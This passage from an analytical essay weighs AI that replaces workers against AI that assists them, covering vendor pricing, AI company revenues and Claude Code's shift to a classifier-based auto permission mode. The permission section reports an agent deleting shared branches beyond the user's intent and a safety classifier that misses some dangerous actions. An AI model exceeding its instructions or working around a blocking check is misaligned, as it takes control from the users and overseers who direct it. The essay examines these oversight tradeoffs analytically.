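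Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation produces less wealth. He imagines the ancient Greeks inventing machines to do all the work of their time, such as making pots and weaving tunics. They would have had plenty of leisure but no vaccines or aircraft. Most of the improvement in living standards since then came from doing new things, often with tools that gave people new abilities.

He accepts some automation but argues that technologists, business leaders and policymakers all have too much reason to prefer it. Researchers like to measure their machines against people, managers can see exactly which wages they would save, and the American tax system favours income from capital over income from work.

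Google DeepMind still measures AI against people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) sets out the aspects of human cognition that an AGI system should be able to match. But this does not limit developers to imitating people. The highest performance level in Morris and colleagues' scheme requires a system to outperform everyone, and their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist. AlphaFold gave biologists a new tool, much like those Brynjolfsson wants.

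The argument is therefore stronger against products designed to copy a job than against research that uses people as a benchmark. It is also weaker if, as Agrawal and colleagues argue, automating one person's task creates opportunities for others.

### The claim that an ideology drives AI research

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that computer science is in the grip of an "ideological vision" that treats AGI as the highest possible pursuit. They accept that ideology does not determine which technologies are feasible, but say it affects what firms, researchers and funding agencies work on. If the most admired achievement in a field is a machine that needs no human help, talented researchers may consider a better tool for electricians a minor project.

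Acemoglu and colleagues have limited evidence for this. They say that no authoritative estimates exist of how much AI investment goes to automation, and they rely on anecdotes and an informal assessment. They also define AGI as machines that exceed all human capabilities, which is more demanding than OpenAI's definition, which covers "most economically valuable work". The field has always had more than one vision. Acemoglu and colleagues quote the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who hoped in 1960 for a close partnership between human brains and computers.

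A forecast could have the same effect as an ideology. Acemoglu and colleagues note that firms that expect AGI within a few years may see little point in developing tools for workers, because AGI would soon make the tools obsolete. Even a manager who would prefer to help electricians could reach that conclusion. Evidence that AGI was further away would then change the manager's plans, but it might not change those of someone who valued AGI for its own sake. Commercial incentives are another possible explanation, and Acemoglu and colleagues give them more space than they give ideology.

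They also give a practical reason to expect more assistants. A product that replaces an expert has to be right almost all the time, while an assistant can be useful even if it is often wrong, because the expert can ignore its mistakes. An agent that fails 84% of freelance projects is a poor replacement for a freelancer but might be a good assistant. This reason weakens as the failure rate falls.

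*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that researchers should give up AGI as their overriding goal. That would make it less prestigious to build AI that replaces people, but developers could still build it for customers who wanted it.

### A yardstick or a plan

Even a developer that wants people to stay involved has good reasons to define AGI by what a system can do alone. Students sit exams alone so that teachers can tell who knows the answers, which does not mean students should always work alone. Testing AI with people is also harder, because the result depends on who takes part and how well they know the tool. Regulators need to know what a system could do unsupervised, even if its developer advises against using it that way.

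A high benchmark score can also be used to argue for augmentation. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, told TechCrunch that the GDPval results meant people could hand some of their work to AI and do more valuable things, in an interview reprinted by BusinessGhana as *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) is more sceptical of measures presented as neutral. It treats "Levels of AGI" as an example of a definition that aims, at least initially, only to provide a common language.

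While agents fail most projects, even a firm that wants to replace freelancers has to sell them assistants, so selling assistants does not settle which reading is right. A developer's behaviour is more informative when its product can work without the person. The developer of the claims tool should be willing to release version B, which scores worse on its own but helps handlers more, if AGI is only a yardstick, but will keep improving version A until the handlers are unnecessary if AGI is its plan.

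Outsiders could tell whether a developer's statement is a plan or a measure by looking at what the developer rewards during training, which scores decide whether it releases a model, and whether it has any targets for the people who use its products. Few developers publish enough to check this. Mechanize's stated aim is clearly a plan, while Morris and colleagues' levels are closer to a measure. OpenAI's charter could be either, but the company's automated researcher is a product goal with a deadline. *Research acceleration* promises human supervision but sets no minimum for how much people will still decide.

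## Wages as the market for AI products

The world spends far more on wages than on software, so a vendor that replaces labour can hope to charge much more than one that sells workers a tool. If this is right, a developer has a commercial reason to keep improving the version of its product that works without human workers, regardless of what its managers think about the effect on people.

Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, estimates that workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide, according to Dyos. The research firm Gartner put worldwide software spending in 2025 at about $1.2 trillion. If AI vendors captured 2% of the world's wages, they would earn as much as the whole software industry.

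AI companies could not collect anything like the full $60 trillion in wages. An employer gains nothing by replacing its staff with AI that costs as much as they do, and much of the total pays for work such as nursing and building, which software can't do alone.

### How investors describe the market

Investors make the fullest version of the argument. In *Services*, Julien Bek, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, gives the example of a company that pays $10,000 a year for accounting software and $120,000 for an accountant to close the books. He says that customers spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software. Bek wants start-ups to close the books for such companies. He calls a product that helps a professional a "copilot" and one that delivers the finished work an "autopilot".

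Bek advises start-ups to begin with work that companies already outsource. These companies have accepted that outsiders can do the work, and they have a budget for it. Changing suppliers is also easier than dismissing staff. But he describes in-house work as the long-term market. One of his examples is insurance claims, where he values the labour at $50–80 billion a year. An AI vendor following his advice would first compete with the outside firms that handle claims for insurers, and later with insurers' own claims handlers.

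AI could do some of this work without taking anyone's job. Bek says the United States has lost about 340,000 accountants in five years while demand has grown. He also says most large companies negotiate seriously with only the top fifth of their suppliers, because it isn't worth paying people to deal with the rest. An AI system that negotiated with the others would do work that nobody does now.

Sequoia has a financial interest in the argument because it invests in companies that sell such products. Its *Partnering with Auctor*, which announces one of these investments, again measures a market by its labour costs, this time more than $500 billion a year for consultants who install business software. The sceptical newsletter writer Linas says the investors Y Combinator, a16z and Bessemer make nearly the same case. Their agreement may show where start-ups can raise money, but it is not independent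 evidence that customers will pay.

Anthropic used similar reasoning when it filed to go public in October 2026. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, the company effectively suggested a market of $40 trillion, its estimate of the economic value that knowledge workers produced worldwide in 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* puts this at about a third of the world economy. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives Anthropic's revenue for the 12 months to September as about $35 billion, which is less than a tenth of 1% of that market.

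Companies often quote a "total addressable market", meaning the revenue they would have if they made every possible sale. When the press first reported that Anthropic would claim a market of more than $30 trillion, the venture investor Alex Brunicki said the market for such products was "essentially the labor market for that work output". But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, reports that Brunicki also expected professional investors to treat the figure as a mission statement. Nolan compares the figure with Uber's 2019 claim to a $6 trillion market, which counted travel in all private cars and on all public transport. An analyst quoted in the article calls Anthropic's figure absurd.

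### Pricing per user, per task and per outcome

To collect part of a wage, a vendor needs a suitable way to charge. Business software vendors usually charge a fixed fee for each person with access. Microsoft launched its 365 Copilot assistant for businesses in 2023 at $30 per user per month.

Under per-task pricing, the customer pays each time the system does something, whether or not it succeeds. Salesforce launched its Agentforce product in 2024 at $2 per conversation. In a variant of this, some developers charge for the amount of text a model processes, measured in units called tokens.

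Under per-outcome pricing, the customer pays only for an agreed result. Intercom launched its customer service agent, Fin, in 2023 at $0.99 per resolved conversation. Sierra charges $5 per resolved request, compared with about $20 for a human agent, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Julien Bek* (2026), a summary of an interview with Bek. Bek's firm, Sequoia, has invested in Sierra, but his figures show how a vendor can set its price relative to a wage.

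The parties also have to agree on what counts as a result. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, so its count will include some people who gave up.

In an example with invented figures, a company receives 500,000 customer questions a year and has 100 employees, who answer 5,000 each. A vendor can charge $40 a month for each employee who uses its assistant, or $1 for each question its AI resolves alone.

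| Employees | Questions the AI resolves alone | Revenue if priced per user | Revenue if priced per outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | $48,000 | $0 |
| 70 | 150,000 | $33,600 | $150,000 |
| 40 | 300,000 | $19,200 | $300,000 |

With per-user pricing, the vendor loses $480 a year for every job the company cuts, so it could lose money by improving its assistant if the company then needs fewer people to use it. With per-outcome pricing, the vendor gains $5,000 a year for every employee whose questions the AI takes over.

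Bek describes a related problem for companies that sell copilots to professionals. If a company sells an AI tool to law firms and then starts selling finished contracts, it competes with its own customers. He expects this to help start-ups that have no such customers to lose.

However, outcome pricing does not require replacement. A vendor could charge an insurer for every claim that a handler settles with the AI's help. The vendor's revenue would then depend on the number of claims settled this way, and the insurer could cut or keep its staff without changing what it paid the vendor.

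### Why a replacement can earn 31 times as much

Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year. An AI assistant priced at $40 a month would bring its vendor $480 a year. A system that replaces the worker for a quarter of the wage would bring in $15,000, about 31 times as much.

This does not mean the replacement is 31 times as useful. If the worker's output is worth exactly what the employer pays for it, and the assistant increases that output by 30%, the assistant creates $18,000 of value a year.

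| Product | Value to the employer | Price | Vendor's share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | $18,000 | $480 | 2.7% |
| Replacement | $60,000 | $15,000 | 25% |

The replacement is worth about 3.3 times as much as the assistant, and its vendor keeps about 9.4 times as large a share of the value. Multiplying these gives the 31-fold difference. If the assistant's vendor could also charge a quarter of the value, it would earn $4,500, and the replacement's vendor would earn only 3.3 times as much.

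Most of the difference therefore comes from what vendors can measure and charge for. An employer that no longer pays a salary knows exactly how much it has saved. But an extra 30% of output might appear as shorter queues, more careful letters or an earlier end to the working day. The employer may not know how much of that came from the assistant, or may have no use for it.

Competition could reduce the replacement's price too. A wage is roughly the most an employer would pay to replace someone, but if several vendors sold equally good systems, the price might fall towards the cost of running them. At $2,000 a year, a vendor would earn only about four times as much from the replacement as from the assistant, and most of the saved wage would go to the employer or its customers, though the workers would still have lost their jobs. A system that works all day also needs more computing power than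 an assistant used occasionally, so the vendor's profit would rise by less than its revenue.

### What AI companies earn from now

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who pay for what they use, rather than a fixed fee per worker. In 2025, these customers brought in about $3.8 billion of its nearly $4.6 billion in revenue, while subscriptions brought in $789 million, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects subscriptions to disappear.

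An AI company that charges by usage doesn't automatically lose revenue when a customer cuts staff, but it doesn't need customers to cut staff to earn that revenue either. A programmer who directs Claude all day can use as many tokens as an agent that runs alone, and Anthropic would earn the same revenue from both.

Developers can also earn much more from augmentation by charging for use than by charging $40 a month. The median OpenAI researcher uses $600 of AI a day, which adds up to $150,000 over 250 working days. That is ten times the revenue from replacement in the example, and the researchers kept their jobs. OpenAI is an extreme case, since it doesn't have to pay customer prices for its own models, and few employers would spend so much on each worker. But a developer that wants people to stay involved can still earn more than $480 a year per worker.

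The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that a group of customers that spent $100 on Claude a year earlier was spending about $900 by September 2026. Some of the extra money could have come from saved wages. It could equally have come from new software projects or money that used to go to other suppliers, and the total does not show which.

OpenAI's revenue is just as hard to interpret. It reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits the company's recovery to new models, price cuts and agents that help customers automate work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said business customers now provide more than half of its revenue, according to Sina's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026). Much of the rest presumably comes from individuals, who have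 no wage bill to cut.

Prices also seem to follow competition and computing costs more closely than they follow wages. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports Anthropic's claim that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, partly through a lower price. The wages of people who might otherwise do those tasks had not fallen by 40%. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that some business customers object to their bills, and that one chief executive called the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential". These customers are comparing Claude with other AI models, even if it costs much less than an employee.

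### Klarna's partial return to human staff

Customer service should be one of the easiest places to turn wages into AI revenue, because companies can count the questions answered. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. Klarna said this was equal to the work of 700 full-time agents.

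In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person, but it kept its AI assistant and did not plan to restore its old workforce.

Klarna's case is therefore weak evidence that replacement fails, and better evidence that a company can overestimate the savings, because the cost of a chat is easier to measure than the quality of the answer. Per-outcome pricing has the same problem. A vendor that charges for each resolved question earns as much from a barely adequate answer as from an excellent one, so its revenue can overstate how well its product has replaced people.

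### McKinsey's survey of employers

If AI were already saving employers large amounts in wages, more of them should be reporting higher profits. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people at companies and other organisations in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report from the consulting firm McKinsey. Only 37% said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. McKinsey describes this share as essentially unchanged from the previous year, when it was 39% according to IT Brief UK.

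The effect on staff numbers was also smaller than employers had expected. In the 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce over the next year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had. The share expecting cuts over the next year has risen to 39%, but the earlier overestimate is a good reason to treat that figure with caution.

The profit figure is also limited because it counts how many respondents report any effect, so it would not rise if the same companies were making much more from AI than before. Respondents may not know what caused a change in profit. McKinsey also sells advice on how to profit from AI, so it has an interest in finding that most companies do not yet profit from it.

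Workers were much more positive, and 80% said AI had made them more productive. This fits the example of the $40 assistant, whose user may notice a benefit that never appears in the employer's accounts. But people sometimes misjudge their own productivity, so the assistant may sometimes be worth less than its user thinks.

Some spending on AI also seems to come from software budgets. In the same survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. In those cases, AI companies were taking revenue from other software vendors. About 20% said operating costs had limited their use of AI, which would be surprising if most employers were weighing those costs against much larger savings in wages.

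### Spending ahead of the revenue

Revenue so far shows strong demand for AI that does more work, but capturing wages on the scale that investors describe is still only a hope. The pull towards replacing workers is most visible in customer service, where vendors already charge for work that people used to do. Elsewhere, AI companies have grown quickly by charging for use, and a customer can use a lot of AI without replacing anyone.

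The hope of being paid from labour budgets can affect what developers build, especially once they have spent money on it. Anthropic has signed agreements for computing power, chips and data centres that could cost up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a New York Times count cited by The Indian Express. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* calculates that the company's annual revenue needs to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover such commitments. Revenue of $200 billion would be about a sixth of global software spending in 2025, but only a third of 1% of the world's wages. A company with commitments that large has a reason to design products that customers would pay for from their labour budgets, even before it knows whether they will.

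That reason could become stronger if sales of existing products stop growing. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic's first three quarters of 2026 brought in $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion, so percentage growth slowed sharply. It raises the possibility that customers already buy nearly as much of Claude Code and the company's other products as they want. If so, Anthropic could try to replace workers in other professions, or it could sell them assistants and charge by use, as it already does with programmers.

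## Permission settings and default autonomy in AI agents

A company that charges for AI by usage earns more when its agents work longer without stopping. How long an agent can do so depends partly on its permission mode, the setting that controls which actions it may take without asking. In 2026, Anthropic changed the default permission mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. Users could run the same model in either mode, so this is an unusually clear case of a developer changing how much a product leaves to people without changing the model's capability.

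### Five ways to control a coding agent

Before a coding agent takes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, the software around the model checks the permission mode and then runs the action, asks the user for approval or blocks it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of why this matters. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate versions of a project's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The outcome depends on how the user has set up the agent:

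| Arrangement | Who or what decides | What happens to the command |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | The user, before each action | The agent shows the command and waits |
| Approve a plan | The user, before the work starts | The user can see that the plan includes shared branches, and change it |
| Use a sandbox | A technical barrier | The command cannot reach the server unless the sandbox gives it network access |
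| Use a classifier | A second AI model | The classifier blocks it, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible |
| Never ask | Nobody | The agent deletes the branches |

In Manual mode, Claude Code's ask-every-time setting, the agent can read project files freely but needs approval for most edits, commands and network use. In plan mode, it explores the code and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit anything until the user approves. Once the plan is written, the user can choose to check each edit, ask for a different plan, or leave the remaining approvals to the classifier, which is the first option listed. A user who picks the classifier still directs the work but approves few individual steps.

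Users can combine permission modes, which determine whether an agent has to ask before running a command, with sandboxes, which limit what the command can reach once it runs. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new thing the agent needs. Claude Code has a bypass mode that skips nearly all checks. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where a mistake can do less damage.

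The classifier is the main feature of auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code handles each action in this order:

1. It applies any rules that the user or an administrator has written to allow, forbid or always ask about particular actions.
2. It allows most actions that only read files, and most edits inside the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own explanations, which might talk it into approving something dangerous.
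4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In the version Anthropic described at launch, the classifier first made a quick yes-or-no judgement, then reasoned at more length about anything it had flagged. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second step reduced this to 0.4%.

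The tradeoff for so few interruptions was that the classifier missed 17% of the dangerous actions in a set of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The sample is small, and Anthropic has since revised the classifier.

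### What the developer, administrator and user control

Anthropic decides which modes exist, what the classifier blocks by default, and which mode a session starts in if nobody has chosen one. It can also turn auto mode off remotely. Only Anthropic can change the limits of three and 20 blocks.

An administrator for the organisation deploying the agent can choose a different starting mode for everyone and forbid particular actions in every mode. But if the administrator sets the starting mode to Manual, an employee can still switch to auto mode with a keyboard shortcut, unless the administrator has also disabled auto mode.

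The user can choose a mode for one session or for every session on their machine. They can also give instructions in conversation, such as "don't push" (the agent shouldn't upload its changes), and the classifier will block actions that conflict with them. Such an instruction is weaker protection than a written rule because Claude Code shortens long conversations and may drop the message containing it.

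A project's settings file can make terminal sessions start in Manual mode, but not in auto or bypass mode. The project's creators can therefore have sessions start with more human approval, but they can't remove that approval without users' knowledge.

### Similar modes in Codex and Cursor

Other developers have built similar choices into their agents. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode. Anthropic had an outside firm test both alongside Claude Code's auto and bypass modes. Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, also has an Auto-review mode, in which lists of approved commands and a sandbox cover many of the agent's actions and a classifier reviews those that need more judgement.

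Cursor reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent then gets an explanation and can often find a safer way to continue, so only about 7% of chats in this mode involve any interruption. Auto mode is designed similarly, with the agent handling most refusals before a person hears about them.

Such figures describe people who use these modes and do not show how many users start in them. A mode that users have to find and switch on may affect how they work much less than the same mode as a default. Claude Code provides better evidence on the effect of defaults because Anthropic has offered auto mode both as an opt-in setting and as the default.

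### How Claude Code's default changed

Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code as an option in March 2026. The default at the time was to ask before every file edit and command, which *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) described as "purposefully conservative". Auto mode became the default on every plan within about six months.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Anthropic offers auto mode as a preview on its Team plan |
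| 10 July | Auto mode becomes available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | It becomes the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25 September | It becomes the default for interactive sessions that reach Claude through other companies' cloud platforms |
| 28 September | It becomes the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, including Enterprise |

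In August, Anthropic excluded Enterprise customers from the change to give their administrators time to review it. Anthropic's documentation still listed Manual as their starting mode on 23 September. Five days later, Anthropic announced in its release notes that the new default applied to "every plan and provider". The new default does not override a mode that an organisation or user has already set. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, also still start sessions in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise.

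The default has also spread beyond programming tools. On 22 October Anthropic said auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before making the same change for their organisations.

Anthropic has reversed one part of the change. On 29 September it made auto mode the default for some scripted sessions with no user present, but on 16 October it returned them to Manual mode. In Manual mode with no user present, Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance. The quick reversal shows how easily a developer can change a default in either direction.

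### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that many people had stopped reading the prompts, and it cites the 97% approval rate and its study of 1,053 testers as evidence. Requiring constant approval also limits how much an agent can do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) argues that human oversight becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or several run at once.

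Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode, using data from May and June 2026. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. It scored how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of seven or more out of ten meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Harm this serious that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

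These figures do not show that auto mode caused the difference, because users had chosen their mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, so people may have used it more often when the agent could access a live database. In that case, the comparison would overstate how much the classifier helped. It could also understate the benefit if people chose auto mode for longer and more ambitious tasks, which gave the agent more opportunities to do damage.

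The percentages also refer only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto sessions. At the reported percentages, serious harm would have occurred in 63 flagged manual sessions and 72 flagged auto sessions. Auto mode would have the lower rate among flagged sessions but slightly more harm overall. If the systems had flagged fewer auto sessions than manual ones, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than it appears.

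Anthropic also reports that users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. Self-selection could also explain this difference, since the most active programmers may have been the first to try the new mode. More pull requests also give colleagues more to review, and a growing review load was the main cause of reduced human review at the company that He and colleagues studied.

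### What experienced users do

Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy looked at how people used Claude Code before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Anthropic concludes that people gradually stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

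This is plausible, and the reasons for interrupting partly support it. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. But another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. Experienced users may also have given Claude harder tasks, which would need more correction however closely they were watching. They still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

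The rise in automatic approval may partly reflect who kept using the product. That analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Some of these very heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, and people who disliked working with agents would mostly have stopped long before reaching that point.

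Other data from the study also suggest that people supervise agents less closely on harder work. Among customers who build their own products on Claude, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, but only 67% did on complex ones. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help.

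### Fewer questions from the agent

Agents stop to ask users questions as well as to request permission. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. When Claude stopped by itself, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). In February, Anthropic described stops like these as an important kind of oversight and recommended that other developers train their models to ask for clarification.

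According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", although Claude still asks if the user's instructions rely on it. Losing these questions could reduce human influence more than losing permission prompts, because approving routine commands gives users little control over the result, while a clarifying question can let them choose between two ways to build something.

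How much control users lose when an agent works on its own depends on what happens before and after the run. A user who starts with a detailed plan has already made many of the choices. At Adobe, engineers receive finished pull requests to review, and at the self-driving car company Nuro, agents work overnight and return pull requests by morning. People at both companies still judge the result, but they may be less likely to ask for a different approach when they see a finished version than if the agent had asked them at the start.

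### Do defaults lead or follow users?

Anthropic can reasonably claim that it was following its users. By the time it announced the change, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. About half of the active users of the terminal version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost anything.

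Auto mode adds checks for someone who had been using bypass mode. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted it because frequent prompts were leading engineers to bypass permissions entirely. A default that people tolerate may therefore protect them better if they would switch off a stricter one.

However, the 62% figure overstates the demand because it includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again". The share of sessions that began in bypass mode, a quarter, is a better guide to ordinary practice. In the other sessions, some people wanted to approve commands, while others had never looked at the setting.

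The classic evidence that defaults can influence people's choices comes from retirement saving. *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), by the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, examines a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. These employees could opt out, while earlier hires had to opt in. Participation was 86% among those hired under the new rule, compared with 49% among those hired in the year before. Most of the new participants also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund. Hiring date determined which default employees got, so the difference is much better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of people who chose their own default.

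Programmers might be less passive than employees dealing with pension paperwork. An employee can put off the paperwork for years without noticing the consequences, but someone in Manual mode may see dozens of prompts a day and can switch modes in a second. This would explain why so many people had already changed their settings.

The same reasoning suggests that users will be less likely to switch away from auto mode than they were from Manual mode. Every prompt in Manual mode reminds users that they could turn prompts off, and many now include an option that approves the command and switches to auto mode. Claude Code also asks some users who have set another default whether they want to change it. Auto mode interrupts much less, and in the terminal Claude Code announces the new default only once. Users who would prefer to see more of the agent's decisions may not notice that they are missing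 any.

Employers also make the choice for their staff. Garner Health, a health technology company, used its administrator settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. They might have chosen it themselves, but the company could not tell from its usage figures. Anthropic has the same problem in judging its own default, because high use of auto mode after August could mean that people prefer it or that they never changed the setting.

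### An experiment that would settle it

Anthropic could find out by randomly assigning new users to start in Manual or auto mode, while letting everyone switch freely. If defaults only follow what people want, the two groups should end up working in much the same way. If defaults lead, a gap should remain. These invented figures show what each result might look like after six months:

| Starting mode | Sessions in auto mode if defaults follow | Sessions in auto mode if defaults lead |
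|---|---|---|
| Manual | 80% | 45% |
| Auto | 82% | 95% |

A third group could have no default and have to choose a mode before starting. This would show which mode people pick when they have to think about it, although the wording of the question could influence their choice.

The experiment should also compare serious harm across all sessions, not just flagged ones, because random assignment would make the groups similar in other respects. To measure users' influence, researchers could record how often they changed the agent's plan or chose between approaches, and later ask them to explain how the finished code works. If the auto group made as many of these decisions, the new default would have removed a tedious task without removing much control.

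Pro, Max and Team users got the new default about six weeks before Enterprise users, so Anthropic could compare how the two groups' behaviour changed between 14 August and 28 September without running a new experiment. This comparison would be less convincing than a proper experiment because companies on the Enterprise plan differ from individual subscribers, and their administrators could already turn auto mode on.

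Researchers would do best to assign permission settings to whole organisations rather than individuals, since colleagues copy one another's settings and share the work of reviewing code. They could also then count how many programmers each organisation employed a year later. An organisation whose staff can leave several agents running might take on more projects or manage with fewer people, and Anthropic's published figures on auto mode don't show which is more common.

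## Does market demand leave developers a choice?

Anthropic could change Claude Code's default, but it does not control what its competitors sell. The case against replacement products relies on the premises that developers' choices change the mix of augmentation and replacement, and that the change lasts long enough to matter. Both premises are doubtful if customers who want replacement can always buy it from another company.

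### Mechanize's argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, think developers have almost no choice. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that somebody will inevitably build agents that do whole jobs, because these will be far more useful than tools that assist people. In their view, a developer can only speed this up or wait for others to do it.

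Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. If either inventor had given up, the world would have got the telephone anyway. They think whole societies also arrive at the same inventions and institutions independently. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, currency and tax officials.

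These cases give good reason to doubt that one developer could prevent replacement agents from existing, but they are less useful for predicting how soon people would use such agents. Almon Strowger patented his automatic telephone switch in 1891, but the main American telephone company did not adopt automatic exchanges widely until around 1920, a delay that would cover most of a switchboard operator's career.

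Barnett and colleagues also discuss attempts to stop a technology. They accept that the United States held back nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, gas and hydroelectric power could do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. They explain the apparent exception of human cloning by arguing that it would take decades to give any country an advantage, so nobody has had much reason to break the ban.

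Nuclear weapons support Mechanize's argument less than they first appear to. Only nine countries have them, although many more could have built them. Restraint didn't prevent the technology, but it greatly limited how far it spread. This matters for AI because people's influence depends on how widely employers use replacement agents, as well as on whether the agents exist. However, governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons through treaties, inspections and threats; it wasn't the result of firms declining to sell the equipment.

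The argument ends with an example about cleaning rooms. A person cleans faster with a vacuum cleaner than with a broom, but somebody still has to be in the room. If a robot can do the whole job, a manufacturer can build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once without hiring anyone. Barnett and colleagues believe the same logic applies to virtually every job.

This comparison leaves out the arrangements in between. One person might supervise 50 robots and visit only the rooms where a robot got stuck. A thousand robots would need 20 supervisors, whose wages would add little to the price of cleaning a room, so a competitor without supervisors would have only a small advantage. A developer could probably protect those 20 jobs for a long time. But the other cleaners would have lost their jobs, which competition would have made much harder to protect.

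Barnett and colleagues also expect AI to augment people in the short run, because it can't yet do whole jobs, and they concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology they cannot prevent. Both points affect how long developers have a choice. Barnett and colleagues would rather avoid a delay, since they expect full automation to bring medical cures and great wealth. But someone who worries about gradual disempowerment could accept nearly all of their account of history and still think a 20-year delay worthwhile.

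### Why people become bottlenecks

Gwern's older essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* explains in more detail why employers might remove people even from a process that works well. It responds to a proposal from the charity researcher Holden Karnofsky that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves the driving to a person. Gwern calls such systems "tool AIs" and expects AI agents to outcompete them.

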